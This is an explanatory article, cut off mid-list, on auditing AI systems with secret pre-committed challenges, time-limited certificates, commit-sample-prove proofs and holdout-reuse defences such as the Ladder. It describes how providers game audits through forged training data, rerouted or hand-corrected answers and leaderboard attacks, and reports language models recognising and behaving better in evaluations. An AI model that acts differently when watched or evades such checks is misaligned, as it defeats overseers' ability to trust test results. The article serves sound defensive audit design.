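# Secret pre-committed challenges and time-limited certificates in AI auditing

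## What an audit challenge, a commitment and a certificate are

In an AI audit, an independent party examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and other people use its conclusions. For the most capable systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims and evaluation against relevant standards, both based on deep access to non-public information. Many audits are much narrower. The auditor runs the system on a set of test cases, counts the failures and issues a certificate if there are few enough. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met pre-established criteria, and concludes that an independent evaluation must come before certification.

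*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. The insurer wants to keep the model private, and outsiders want to know whether it decides correctly. The insurer is the provider, the company that builds or serves the AI system under audit. The auditor is the independent party that tests the system and issues the certificate. A relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate, such as the insurance regulator, a policyholder or a reinsurer. Suppose the model may fail on at most 5% of cases, where a failure is a decision that a qualified adjuster, applying the terms of the policy, would reverse. Each test claim the auditor gives the model is a challenge, and the 400 test claims in this audit make up the challenge set.

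### How such an audit can mislead

Suppose the auditor finds 8 failures among the 400 claims and issues the certificate. There are four main reasons the regulator may still be wrong to rely on it.

The insurer may have prepared for the challenges. If the 400 claims come from a public collection, or if the auditor has used them before, the insurer can build a model that handles those claims well and others badly. Luck and colleagues did this by forging the training data without changing the training procedure. One of their models reached over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution, and simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data did not detect the forgery. Preparation can also happen by accident. An auditor who tests a model through the provider's API, the interface that customers' software uses, sends the provider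 every challenge in plain text. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) argues that those challenges may still end up in a later training run, even with a contract and a promise to keep no logs.

The insurer may also answer the auditor differently from how it answers its customers. It can send queries from the auditor's account to a better model, or correct the answers by hand. Very few corrections may be enough. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a fairness audit that compares the rates of favourable decisions for two groups. With 200 queries for each group, each answer moves its group's rate by 1/200, so a provider can hide a gap of 0.01 by changing two answers. Hiding a high failure rate takes more corrections. A claims model that fails on 8% of cases would fail on about 32 of the 400 queries, and the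 insurer would have to correct about 20 of those answers.

Even if the company is honest, a language model may recognise a test and behave better during it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of evaluations and of real use and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, which is roughly the probability that a model rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5. Within each family of closed models, the newest did best. The benchmark measures only the ability to recognise a test, and a model that has this ability may not act on it. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a frontier model. The model had remarked so often that it was in a test that the evaluator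 thought its own results unreliable.

Finally, the auditor may pick challenges to suit a desired result. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract can choose easy claims, or try 2,000 and report the most flattering 400. Brundage and colleagues warn of companies that shop for favourable auditors, and note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments. Most technical work on audit manipulation assumes an honest auditor, but *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) studies a platform that acts through a colluding auditor. A hostile auditor could also collect the hardest claims in the archive to make the insurer fail, so an honest provider, too, has reason to want proof that the auditor set the challenges in advance.

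### How a commitment works

A commitment is a short published value that fixes some data without revealing it, and that anyone can check once the data are public. The familiar counterpart is a sealed envelope that one party hands to the other before a contest and opens afterwards. The usual digital version relies on a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a 256-bit number. The same file always yields the same number, a change of one comma yields an entirely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same number. In the insurer's audit the procedure has four steps:

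1. Commit. The auditor writes the 400 claims into a file, draws a long random number (the salt), places it in front of the file and hashes the two together. The auditor publishes the hash and keeps both the file and the salt secret.
2. Wait. The insurer freezes its model. Only then does the auditor put the claims to the model and record the decisions.
3. Reveal. The auditor publishes the file and the salt, or gives them to the regulator.
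4. Check. Anyone who has the file and the salt hashes them again and compares the result with the value from the first step.

A commitment is useful because it is binding and hiding. Binding means that the auditor cannot swap the data afterwards. An auditor who saw the model's decisions and wanted to replace a claim it got wrong would need a second file with the same hash. Hiding means that the published value reveals nothing about the data, so the insurer cannot use it to prepare the model.

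A commitment needs a salt to hide the claim. Without one, the insurer could hash its own guesses and look for a match. *TRUST* (2026) proposes a scheme in which several auditors vote Pass or Fail in secret, so at most two guesses would reveal an unsalted vote. Claims are longer than votes, but a standard form with six fields and ten possible entries in each still allows only a million combinations. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, salted and hashed 100,000 items in 200 milliseconds on a laptop, and at that speed a million guesses take two seconds. Their protocol uses a 32-byte salt for each item. With a salt of that length, the insurer would have to guess both the claim and the salt, which has about 10^77 possible values.

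Karamuk and colleagues commit to each item in a private collection separately, so the holder can open a few for inspection and keep the rest secret for later use. They count any item the holder should open but doesn't as a failure, because otherwise the holder could refuse to open the embarrassing ones.

A commitment proves only that the data existed in that form at that time. It does not prove that the auditor chose the claims fairly or made only one commitment. Someone can cheat without breaking any cryptography by secretly making five commitments and opening the most convenient one. Karamuk and colleagues calculate the gain for someone who holds 1,000 items, ten of them bad, and must open a random tenth of them. A single draw misses all ten bad items with probability 0.35, but with five secret draws, the probability that at least one misses them all rises to 0.88. Protocols therefore add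 rules about who may commit, how often and in what order.

The insurer can make a commitment as well. Luck and colleagues explain that if it publishes a commitment to its model before the audit, it cannot later switch to another model unnoticed, provided that it also proves for each decision that the committed model produced it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) describes a sealed audit in which the auditor commits to a selection of ordinary customers' claims. Before the month's first claim arrives, the auditor draws a random list of positions in the queue (the 17th claim, the 52nd and so on), publishes a commitment to the list and opens it only after the model has decided every claim. Hiding prevents the insurer and the model from knowing at the moment of decision which claims will count, and binding prevents the auditor from dropping a claim after seeing how it went. The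 audit requires somebody independent of the insurer who can judge the decisions afterwards without giving the system any sign of which claims are under review.

### Why a pass is a statistical claim

The 400 challenges are a sample of all the claims that the model will decide. A model that fails on 6% of all claims may by chance fail on a smaller share of these 400. The auditor can therefore use the number of failures to calculate only an upper bound on the true failure rate and the risk that this bound is wrong.

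The exact one-sided bound, which statisticians call the Clopper–Pearson bound, has a simple definition. Let n be the number of challenges, k the number of failures, and α the risk of error that the relying party accepts, for example 0.05. The bound U is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures in n independent trials would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) · U^i · (1 − U)^(n − i) = α

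Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i challenges out of n. If the true failure rate were higher than U, a result this good would be even less likely. When there are no failures, only the first term of the sum remains, so (1 − U)^n = α and U = 1 − α^(1/n). For 300 challenges and α = 0.05, α^(1/n) is about 0.990, so U is about 0.01. An auditor who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore state with 95% confidence that the model fails on at most about 1% of cases. For the weaker criterion of 5%, 59 claims without a failure are enough, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05.

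The 95% means that a model with a failure rate at or above the bound would get a result this good in at most one audit out of twenty. It is not the probability that this particular model is sound, which also depends on how common bad models are among the models audited.

deVadoss works with 400 challenges, a threshold of 5% and a stricter α of 0.025. An auditor may then certify a system only if it fails on 11 challenges or fewer, which is 2.75% of the sample and well below the threshold. The chance of passing falls steeply as the true failure rate rises:

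| True failure rate | Probability of passing |
|---|---|
| 2.13% | 0.85 |
| 2.65% | 0.63 |
| 3.3% | 0.33 |
| 4.6% | 0.04 |
| 6% | 0.002 |

The rule protects the relying party but can be unfair to the provider. A model that fails on 3.3% of claims is well within the criterion, yet it will fail the audit two times in three. Using more challenges reduces this unfairness. With 1,600 challenges, the same model passes with probability 0.91.

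The bound assumes that the auditor draws the challenges independently and at random from a stated mix of claims, and that someone grades the answers correctly. It applies to the average failure rate over that mix, not to the rate for each kind of claim. Suppose a model fails on 2% of ordinary claims and on 15% of a rare kind that makes up one claim in a hundred. Its average failure rate is 2.13%, so it passes deVadoss's audit with probability 0.85, even though its failure rate on the rare claims is three times the permitted rate. The formula also can't correct for false answers. If the insurer has edited the model's decisions, the bound doesn't apply to the system that customers will use.

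### What a certificate has to state

A certificate is a signed statement that a specified system met a stated criterion, within a stated scope and period. A relying party can use it only if it contains at least the following:

- The exact version of the system. A product name is too vague, since the insurer can change the model behind it. deVadoss uses a digest, that is, a hash, of a frozen configuration: the model version, its prompts, tools, memory and resource limits. *Attestable Audits* (2025) requires hashes of the model's code and of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and also ties the result to an approved version of the audit.
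- The criterion, with its metric and its threshold. For the insurer this is wrong decisions, as an adjuster would judge them under the policy terms, on at most 5% of claims.
- The scope, meaning the kinds of claims and their proportions, and whatever the auditor left out. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to give the reason for each exclusion, including a company's refusal of access.
- The confidence, preferably with the raw counts: 97.5%, from 8 failures in 400 challenges.
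- The date or event that ends it. The insurer's certificate might run for six months, or until any change to the model, its prompts or its tools if that comes sooner.

deVadoss adds a fallback, an arrangement that takes over when the certificate lapses; in the insurer's case, human staff could decide the claims. Which changes should end a certificate is harder to settle. Brundage and colleagues ask for clear criteria in each certificate for what counts as a material change, and acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on what those should be.

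The European Union's AI Act requires less. Its *Annex VII*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires one kind of certificate for high-risk systems to contain the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for validity, and the data needed to identify the system. It does not require a confidence level. The provider must report any change to the system that could affect compliance, and the body that issued the certificate decides whether the change calls for a new assessment or only a supplement to the old one.

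### Challenges, dates and criteria

People who argue about whether audits should be secret may have three different things in mind. One is the challenges themselves, which the auditor has to keep from the insurer until the model is frozen, and for much longer if the auditor plans to reuse them. In some fields there is a second reason to keep them private. Brundage and colleagues note that biosecurity test questions and answer keys may contain information that nobody should publish widely.

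An insurer that knows the week of the audit but none of the claims can still use its best model, or add human reviewers, for that week. A surprise audit prevents this, and so does a sealed audit that samples claims from the whole year, because any week's claims could be checked.

The case for openness is strongest for the criteria, which are the property under test, the metric and the threshold. A regulator who does not know that the limit was 5%, or what counted as a failure, cannot judge how much assurance the certificate gives. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register their questions, metrics and pass marks before the results are in, which also prevents them from adjusting the standard to fit the outcome. An insurer that knows the criterion can train its model to make fewer wrong decisions, as the regulator wants, but one that has seen the 400 claims can pass without making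 that improvement. In practice, the criteria and the challenges are harder to separate, because a detailed enough description of the metric begins to reveal the challenges.

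## Mathematical results on the order of commitments and the reuse of challenges

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The insurer can use one to show that the model behind its published commitment fails on at most 5% of the auditor's 400 claims. The model stays private, and the auditor doesn't have to trust that the insurer ran the right one. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) built such a system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The provider commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on those data produced those weights, and then proves that its answer to any question an outsider asks about either is correct. They report audit costs as low as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier.

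### Why a valid proof can certify a bad model

The insurer proves that its model fails on at most 20 of the 400 claims on a particular list. Applying this result to new claims takes a statistical argument, and every such argument, including the Clopper–Pearson bound, assumes that the model does not depend on the list. An insurer that sees the list before committing to a model can break this assumption. Most crudely, it can commit to a table that gives the right answers for those 400 claims and denies all others. The table makes no errors on the list, so the proof is valid, even though the table will deny every new claim.

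Requiring a second proof that the insurer trained the model honestly does not help. Luck and colleagues show this for decision trees, which sort each case through a series of yes-or-no splits. The insurer puts the audit claims into its training data with their right answers. It then adds near-copies of each claim, with one field raised or lowered slightly, and labels them all "deny". On a form with six numeric fields, this makes 12 near-copies per claim, or 4,800 for the whole set. If a standard learning procedure then keeps splitting until each branch ends in cases with a single label, the finished tree approves a claim only if every field is within that small amount of its value in some audit claim. The insurer has still followed the training procedure exactly. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say their own system does not protect against manipulated training data.

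Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to forged data. Most of the nine either did not specify when the provider would see the test, or relied on the provider to supply honest data or an honest model.

### Commit, sample, prove

The remedy is to fix the order of events. Luck and colleagues set out a protocol with three moves:

1. Commit. The insurer sends the auditor a commitment to its model.
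2. Sample. Only then does the auditor draw n claims, independently and at random, from the mix of claims that the certificate is to cover. It sends them to the insurer.
3. Prove. The insurer runs the model on the claims and proves, in zero knowledge, that the committed model meets the pass mark.

The insurer sees every claim in the second step, but by then it can no longer change the model. A 2022 scheme by Kang and colleagues already used this order. It also required both sides to put a deposit in escrow, and a provider that could not prove the promised accuracy lost its deposit. Luck and colleagues prove a theorem that gives a guarantee about cases outside the test set, which they point out the earlier scheme lacked.

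The theorem applies to any pass-or-fail test for which two error rates hold for every fixed model: the chance that a good model fails and the chance that a bad model passes. If the auditor draws the claims after the commitment, an honest provider with a good model fails the whole protocol no more often than the first rate, and a cheating provider with a bad model passes no more often than the second rate plus the small chance of fooling the proof system.

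The argument is easy if a commitment can fit only one model. That model existed before the claims did, so it can't depend on them, and the second error rate applies directly. Practical commitments are weaker, because a second model that fits the same commitment may exist, even though finding it is infeasible. Luck and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment. They take a provider that often passes, rewind the audit to the moment after the commitment, draw new claims and run the rest again. Because the proof system is sound, they can extract the model that the provider used from each successful run. If both runs yield the same model, it has passed a test on claims drawn after it was fixed, which a bad model rarely does. If they yield different models, the provider has opened one commitment in two ways, which binding makes infeasible.

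### What a pass guarantees

To apply the theorem, an auditor needs a test with known error rates. Let t be the failure rate that the auditor is willing to tolerate and δ a margin for chance. The model passes if its observed failure rate is at most t + δ. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, then bounds the chance that the observed rate is far from the true one:

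Pr(|observed rate − true rate| ≥ δ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nδ²)

With n = 10,000 claims and δ = 0.02, 2nδ² is 8, so the bound is 2·exp(−8), or about 0.00067. Halving the margin δ to 0.01 requires 40,000 claims, four times as many, to keep the same bound.

Suppose the insurer's auditor sets t at 5%. The pass mark is then 7%, or 700 failures in 10,000. A model whose true failure rate is 5% or less fails the audit with probability at most 0.00067, and a model whose true rate is above 9% passes with probability at most 0.00067. The protocol gives no guarantee for a model whose true rate is between 5% and 9%. A pass is therefore evidence that the true rate is at most t + 2δ, which is 9% here. An auditor who wants to certify a true rate of at most 5% with this formula has to set t at 1% and allow only 300 failures.

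That is needlessly strict. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every failure rate, including 50%, where chance fluctuations are largest. They are much smaller at 5%. The exact binomial calculation behind the Clopper–Pearson bound would let the auditor certify 5% after as many as 430 failures, at about the same risk. The theorem works with either rule because it requires only a test with known error rates.

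Fairness criteria need more data. For the gap between two groups' approval rates, Luck and colleagues obtain a pass mark of t + 2δ, a guarantee of t + 4δ and a probability bound of 4·exp(−2mδ²), where m is the size of the smaller group in the sample. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from the smaller group, the bound at δ = 0.02 is 1.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

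The guarantee covers only claims that resemble the auditor's sample. It does not apply if next year's claims differ from this year's, or if the auditor's test claims differ visibly from real ones. The second case matters for language models that can recognise a test. A provider could commit on time to a model that behaves well whenever a claim looks like an auditor's, without knowing any of the claims in advance.

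The order of events also does not help when the certificate depends on data that only the provider supplies. Differentially private training adds enough random noise to hide the influence of any one person's record. A provider can prove that it added the noise correctly and still cheat by entering one person's record fifty times, because the noise is only enough to hide one copy. This attack does not involve an audit set, so the timing of the auditor's reveal makes no difference. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, which would expose the copies, but they leave an efficient version to future work.

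### Letting a public random value choose the sample

Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor follows the protocol, but nobody else can check whether the auditor drew the claims at random. The same doubt arises whenever the owner of a private test set shows a few cases as evidence that the rest are good.

Election officials and committee organisers have long dealt with this problem by fixing the pool in public before using a random value that nobody controls to pick from it. Karamuk and colleagues give as examples RFC 3797, a 2004 internet document on selecting committee members from a published list, and election audits that draw ballots from an inventory completed before the draw. They credit *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) with combining commitments and fair random choices to oversee automated decisions. By their account, the article also discussed the danger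 that someone might repeat a draw until they got a favourable result, and proposed using a public randomness beacon for the draw. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues cite Kroll's 2015 work as among the first proposals to use zero-knowledge proofs in audits.

NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, implements this practice in software. Suppose the auditor keeps 1,000 test claims private so it can reuse them, but the regulator wants evidence that the recorded answers are right. They agree that the auditor will reveal a random tenth of the claims.

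1. The auditor hashes each claim with its own salt, and signs the list of hashes.
2. It sends the signed list to several independently run servers, and each records the time of arrival.
3. All of them wait for a later value from a randomness beacon. NoCherry uses drand, a network of computers that jointly produce a new value every three seconds.
4. The beacon value and the hash of the signed list together determine which 100 claims the auditor must open. Each server works out the selection and signs a receipt.
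5. The auditor opens those claims. Anyone with the receipts can repeat the calculation and check that they are the right ones.

In NoCherry, the auditor writes the number of the current beacon round into the signed list, and every server uses the value from two rounds later. A server that receives the list too late must refuse it. If each server instead used the next beacon value after the list arrived, two servers could receive the same list just before and just after a new value appeared and select different samples, and the auditor could keep the sample it preferred. Karamuk and colleagues tested this alternative with three servers and an artificial delay. When the arrivals were spread over 1.5 seconds, the servers disagreed in 30 of 60 trials. With NoCherry's rule, servers that accepted a list never disagreed in 630 trials, but the auditor has between two and five seconds to reach all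 the servers.

A draw of this kind could also replace the auditor's choice in the second step of commit-sample-prove. The auditor would register its archive of claims, the insurer would register its model, and the next beacon value would determine the challenges. Karamuk and colleagues mention concurrent work by Couteau, Melissaris and Paris that derives public audit sets from a lottery or a beacon but has no implementation.

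### Repeated draws and the name rule

Secret repeated draws are a danger here too. If ten of the auditor's 1,000 claims have wrong answers, a random tenth misses them all with probability 0.35, and the best of five with probability 0.88. The first figure comes from counting samples:

C(990, 100) / C(1000, 100) ≈ 0.35

The auditor can easily get extra draws by changing a salt or swapping two claims in the list, since either change alters the list's hash and therefore the selection. It can register five such lists and show the regulator only the receipts for the best draw. Each draw catches a bad claim with probability 0.65, so all five do with probability 0.65^5, or about 0.12, and at least one catches none with probability about 0.88. With eleven lists, that probability rises to 0.99. More widespread flaws are harder to hide. With fifty bad claims, a single draw misses them all with probability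 0.0045, and the best of five does with probability 0.022.

Hidden attempts also make cheating much harder to deter. Karamuk and colleagues consider a cheater with a single bad item, which a 10% sample has a 1 in 10 chance of catching. A penalty of at least nine times the gain from cheating then deters it. If the cheater can make five hidden attempts, it is caught only if all five samples include the item. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so the penalty must be at least 99,999 times the gain.

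The name rule limits the auditor to one draw. Before the audit, the regulator fixes the servers whose receipts it will require and a name for the audit, made up of the auditor's public key, a label and a serial number. Each server may register only one list under each name. The regulator accepts a sample only if all the required servers have signed receipts for the same list. One honest server is enough to prevent a second list from collecting a full set of receipts, because that server will sign for only one list even if all the others collude with the auditor.

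Because the beacon value is public, the auditor learns which claims it must open before the regulator hears anything. If it dislikes the result, it can say that a server was down and ask to start again under a new name. The regulator therefore has to ask every required server, after the draw, what the auditor registered under the old name. If any server holds a list with the auditor's signature, that list counts as the audit, and the auditor fails unless it can produce the complete set of receipts and opened claims. This rule is hard on an honest auditor that suffers a real outage, but without it an auditor could escape any bad draw by claiming an outage.

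The rule does not constrain an auditor that can appear under several identities, because anyone can easily create a new signing key. The scheme's operator must therefore control who takes part. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use NoCherry in a video benchmark that admits institutions by invitation and gives each one a single identity.

A more basic limit is that the draw tests only the claims the auditor committed to. If the auditor dropped 200 awkward claims from its archive before hashing the rest, every later step would still succeed. Election auditors have the same problem, and use a separate check to establish that the inventory of ballots is complete. An AI auditor would need a similar check, such as comparing the committed list with the insurer's own register of claims.

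### How results use up a hidden test set

Claims are no longer secret once they are opened. If the auditor opens a random tenth of its 1,000 claims at each audit, it will have opened about 65% of them after ten audits. Commit-sample-prove exposes more claims, because the insurer sees the entire set in a single audit. Luck and colleagues conclude that auditors must regularly collect fresh data, use further cryptography to hide the challenges during the audit, or audit continuously on real users' data.

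An insurer can learn something from a claim's results without ever seeing the claim. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on the public scoreboards of machine learning competitions, where participants submit answers to a hidden test and see their score. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that scored at least half, and takes a majority vote among them for each question. The kept submissions agree with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. With k submissions and n hidden answers, the final score exceeds the true one by an amount of order √(k/n).

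If an audit uses 400 hidden claims with yes-or-no answers, a random submission gets 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The submissions that get at least 200 right average about 52%. After 400 random submissions, a majority vote among those better ones gets about 71% of the hidden claims right, although it uses no information about insurance and would get 50% on fresh claims. After 20 submissions, it gets about 55%. A few annual audits therefore reveal little about the hidden answers, but an insurer that could have every experimental version of its model scored would soon learn a lot about them.

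Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain the general problem with reusing a holdout, a set of test cases that an analyst keeps out of training. On first use, the model is independent of the holdout, so the usual bounds apply. Once the analyst adjusts the model in response to a result, the new model depends on the holdout, and those bounds may no longer hold. Choosing between two versions by their scores is enough to create this dependence, even if the analyst intends no harm.

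### What each result costs

Dwork and colleagues measure the damage by counting the histories the provider could have seen. If everything the provider has learned so far fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k such histories. Each history fixes the provider's next model, so the ordinary bound holds for that model. The risk that the bound fails for the history that actually occurred is therefore at most 2^k times the ordinary risk.

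This makes it possible to calculate how much each audit weakens the guarantee. Suppose the auditor reuses a hidden set with δ = 0.02 and tells the insurer only "pass" or "fail", which is one bit. With 10,000 claims, the bound on the risk is 0.00067 for the first audit. By the eleventh, the insurer has seen ten results, so there are 1,024 possible histories and the bound has grown to 0.69, which is nearly useless. The auditor can restore the original bound with a larger set. Each earlier result requires ln 2 / (2δ²), or 866, extra claims, so the eleventh audit needs a set of about 18,700. Using a fresh set for each of the eleven audits would have taken 110,000 claims.

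If the auditor reports the exact number of failures, the saving disappears. There are 10,001 possible answers, so by the same formula each report requires about 11,500 extra claims, more than a fresh set would need. This is a worst-case count, and real providers may exploit the reports far less. Still, it explains why an auditor who plans to reuse a hidden set should publish as little as possible about each result, even though relying parties want the raw counts.

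When one of the two answers is rare, the set can be smaller still. The auditor sets a budget of, say, two failed audits, after which it retires the set. Dwork and colleagues call this method SparseValidate. Before the hundredth audit there are only 4,951 possible histories, with zero, one or two failures among the first 99. A set of about 20,600 claims is enough to keep the risk across all of them at its original level. The method suits an insurer that makes many small updates to a sound model and usually passes, since one that keeps failing uses up the budget almost at once.

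The paper's best-known result is a second method, Thresholdout, which can also return numbers. In the insurer's case, the insurer measures its failure rate on its own data. The auditor computes the rate on the hidden set and checks whether the two differ by more than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise. If the rates are close, the auditor confirms the insurer's figure, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden claims. If they are far apart, it returns the hidden figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. The auditor stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

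The noise comes from differential privacy. If no single hidden claim can noticeably change the answers, a provider can't use the answers to fit its model to particular claims. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the set, as long as the number of mismatches stays below roughly the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* gives a limit of only about as many questions as the size of the set under naive reuse, where each question may depend on earlier answers.

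These results describe growth rates, and their constants are very large. For 100 questions, a budget of two mismatches, an accuracy of 0.02 and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires about 69 million claims. An auditor who needs only a pass or a fail is far better off using the simple count. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can accurately answer more than about n² questions if an adversary knows the true distribution of cases and chooses each question based on earlier answers.

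### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt avoid that ceiling by answering fewer questions. A competition scoreboard needs to show only each participant's best result so far. Their mechanism, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score.

Suppose that the margin is one percentage point and that an insurer submits four versions of its model:

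| Version | Failure rate on the hidden set | Rate the insurer sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 6% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 6% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 5% |
| 4 | 4.9% | 5% |

The insurer can't tell whether version 2 was slightly better than version 1 or much worse, so it can't build on small accidental gains. The proof again counts possible histories. With a margin of one point, the displayed rate can fall only about a hundred times, however many versions the insurer submits, so a short record of when it fell and to what value describes everything the insurer has learned. The error of the scoreboard is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) for k submissions. Making a hundred times as many submissions increases the error tenfold on an ordinary scoreboard under the majority-vote attack, but barely increases it on the Ladder.

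Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. In a simulation with 4,000 hidden answers, the majority-vote attack produced a strongly inflated score on an ordinary scoreboard but only a small error on the Ladder. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as the official one, with only a few neighbouring places swapped among the top ten.

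Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, later showed that a randomised Ladder reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). To halve the error, an organiser then needs about 5.7 times as much data instead of eight times. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant has. If an insurer submitted its model through five subsidiaries, the organiser would need a test set five times as large, so somebody has to check identities here too.

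The Ladder is less suited to certification than to competitions because it reports the best version so far, while a regulator needs to know about the current one. If the insurer's fifth version failed on 12% of claims, the Ladder would still display 5%. An auditor could use it to give feedback during development, but would need a separate test to decide on the certificate.

### How much reuse hurts in practice

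Worst-case theory assumes a provider that extracts all the information it can from its results, which ordinary researchers don't do. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting from normal use of the scoreboard. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that people who use a test set only to see whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) extends the question to AI agents that do machine learning research. The agents adapt to their results, but their successful strategies appear to be simple, and a strategy with a short description can encode little about the peculiarities of a test set.

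This gives an auditor only limited reassurance, because most competitors want a model that works, in addition to winning, whereas a provider trying to deceive an auditor may not have that aim. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* also mentions earlier studies that collected fresh data for well-known image benchmarks. Accuracy shifted on the new data, but the relative progress of the models stayed largely the same. Such a shift preserves a ranking but may invalidate a certificate with a threshold of 5%, which depends on the absolute figure.

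*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulates an attacker that sees only its audit scores and can request 8,000 of them on a panel of 200 cases. The attacker pushed its result past the tolerated error in all 20 runs when the auditor released every score in full. It failed in all 20 when the auditor rounded the scores, used the Ladder or scored each query on a fresh subsample. Even with full scores, the attack never worked on panels of 3,200 cases or more, though it always worked on panels of up to 800.

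The alternative is to avoid reuse. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) tests each version that an agent proposes of itself on new cases. It divides the permitted risk of error among all the versions and metrics, and the calculation is valid only if each version is frozen before anyone collects its test sample. Every update therefore repeats the commit-sample-prove order. If an auditor splits a total risk of 5% equally over ten updates and two metrics, each test has a risk of 0.25%. At a margin of 0.02, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 8,400 fresh claims per update, compared with 4,600 for a single test at 5%.

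## Protocols that hide the challenges from the company that runs the model

In commit-sample-prove, a zero-knowledge proof prevents the insurer from changing its decisions, but the insurer still sees every test claim and can keep a copy for later training. An ordinary audit through the insurer's API prevents neither the changes nor the copying.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a wider conflict, which they call the mutual privacy problem. Each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The auditor needs to know which version of the model it is testing, and may want to see the weights or the training data, which are among the insurer's most valuable secrets. The insurer wants assurance that the auditor is staying within agreed limits, but the easiest way to get it is to watch the auditor's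 queries, which reveals the claims.

They argue that the auditor's secrets are currently much less protected than the provider's. External evaluators usually work through the developer's API and cannot verify a promise not to retain data. For this reason, the creators of the ARC-AGI benchmark tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and held back the fully private one. Evaluators also have little bargaining power, because a developer that dislikes their terms can decline a voluntary evaluation.

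There are two arguments for letting the provider watch. The first is that the provider can help. Anthropic said after one external audit that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that greater access to the model would give auditors much of the same benefit, though the auditors might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. The second argument is that nobody can check the quality of a secret audit. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an independent body accredit the auditors.

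### How few changed answers are enough

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* gives a general rule for the number of answers that a provider must change to pass a fairness audit. Let d be the true gap between the groups' approval rates on the audit queries, ε the largest gap that the auditor permits, and n_min the number of queries from the smaller group. One changed answer moves the gap by at most 1/n_min, so the provider must change at least

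(d − ε) · n_min

answers, rounded up. With 200 queries in each group and an excess of 0.01, that is two. If the smaller group supplies only 40 of the 400 queries, a single changed answer can be enough.

An auditor can try to catch this with canaries, queries for which it already knows what the unaltered answer should be. If the provider changes the answer to a canary, the auditor notices. The probability of catching the provider is

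1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

where n is the number of queries in the audit, m the number of answers that the provider changes, k the number of canaries and q the probability that a canary looks like any other query to the provider. A provider that recognises a canary will leave its answer alone. Each canary therefore exposes the cheating with probability q·m/n, and all k of them miss it with probability (1 − q·m/n)^k.

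Canaries rarely catch a provider that changes only two answers in 400. With q = 0.8, five canaries catch it 2% of the time and fifty catch it 18% of the time. For a 90% chance, the formula gives 575 canaries, which is more than the number of queries in the audit.

The auditor can get the known answers from independent labellers, or by querying the provider's public service as an ordinary customer. Only the second source works for checking the insurer's failure rate, because an insurer that wants a lower rate replaces wrong decisions with right ones, and an independent adjuster will agree with every falsified answer. The auditor has to find out what the insurer tells an ordinary customer with the same claim. If the insurer corrects 20 of 400 decisions, twenty canaries with answers obtained this way detect it with probability 0.56.

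### Hiding the audit set inside a larger one

R²esPIR, the protocol that the same paper proposes, makes the provider answer many more queries than the auditor will look at, and hides which ones count. In the insurer's case it would work as follows:

1. The auditor and the insurer agree on a candidate set of, say, 2,000 claims.
2. The insurer runs its model on all of them and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor a digest that commits it to this table.
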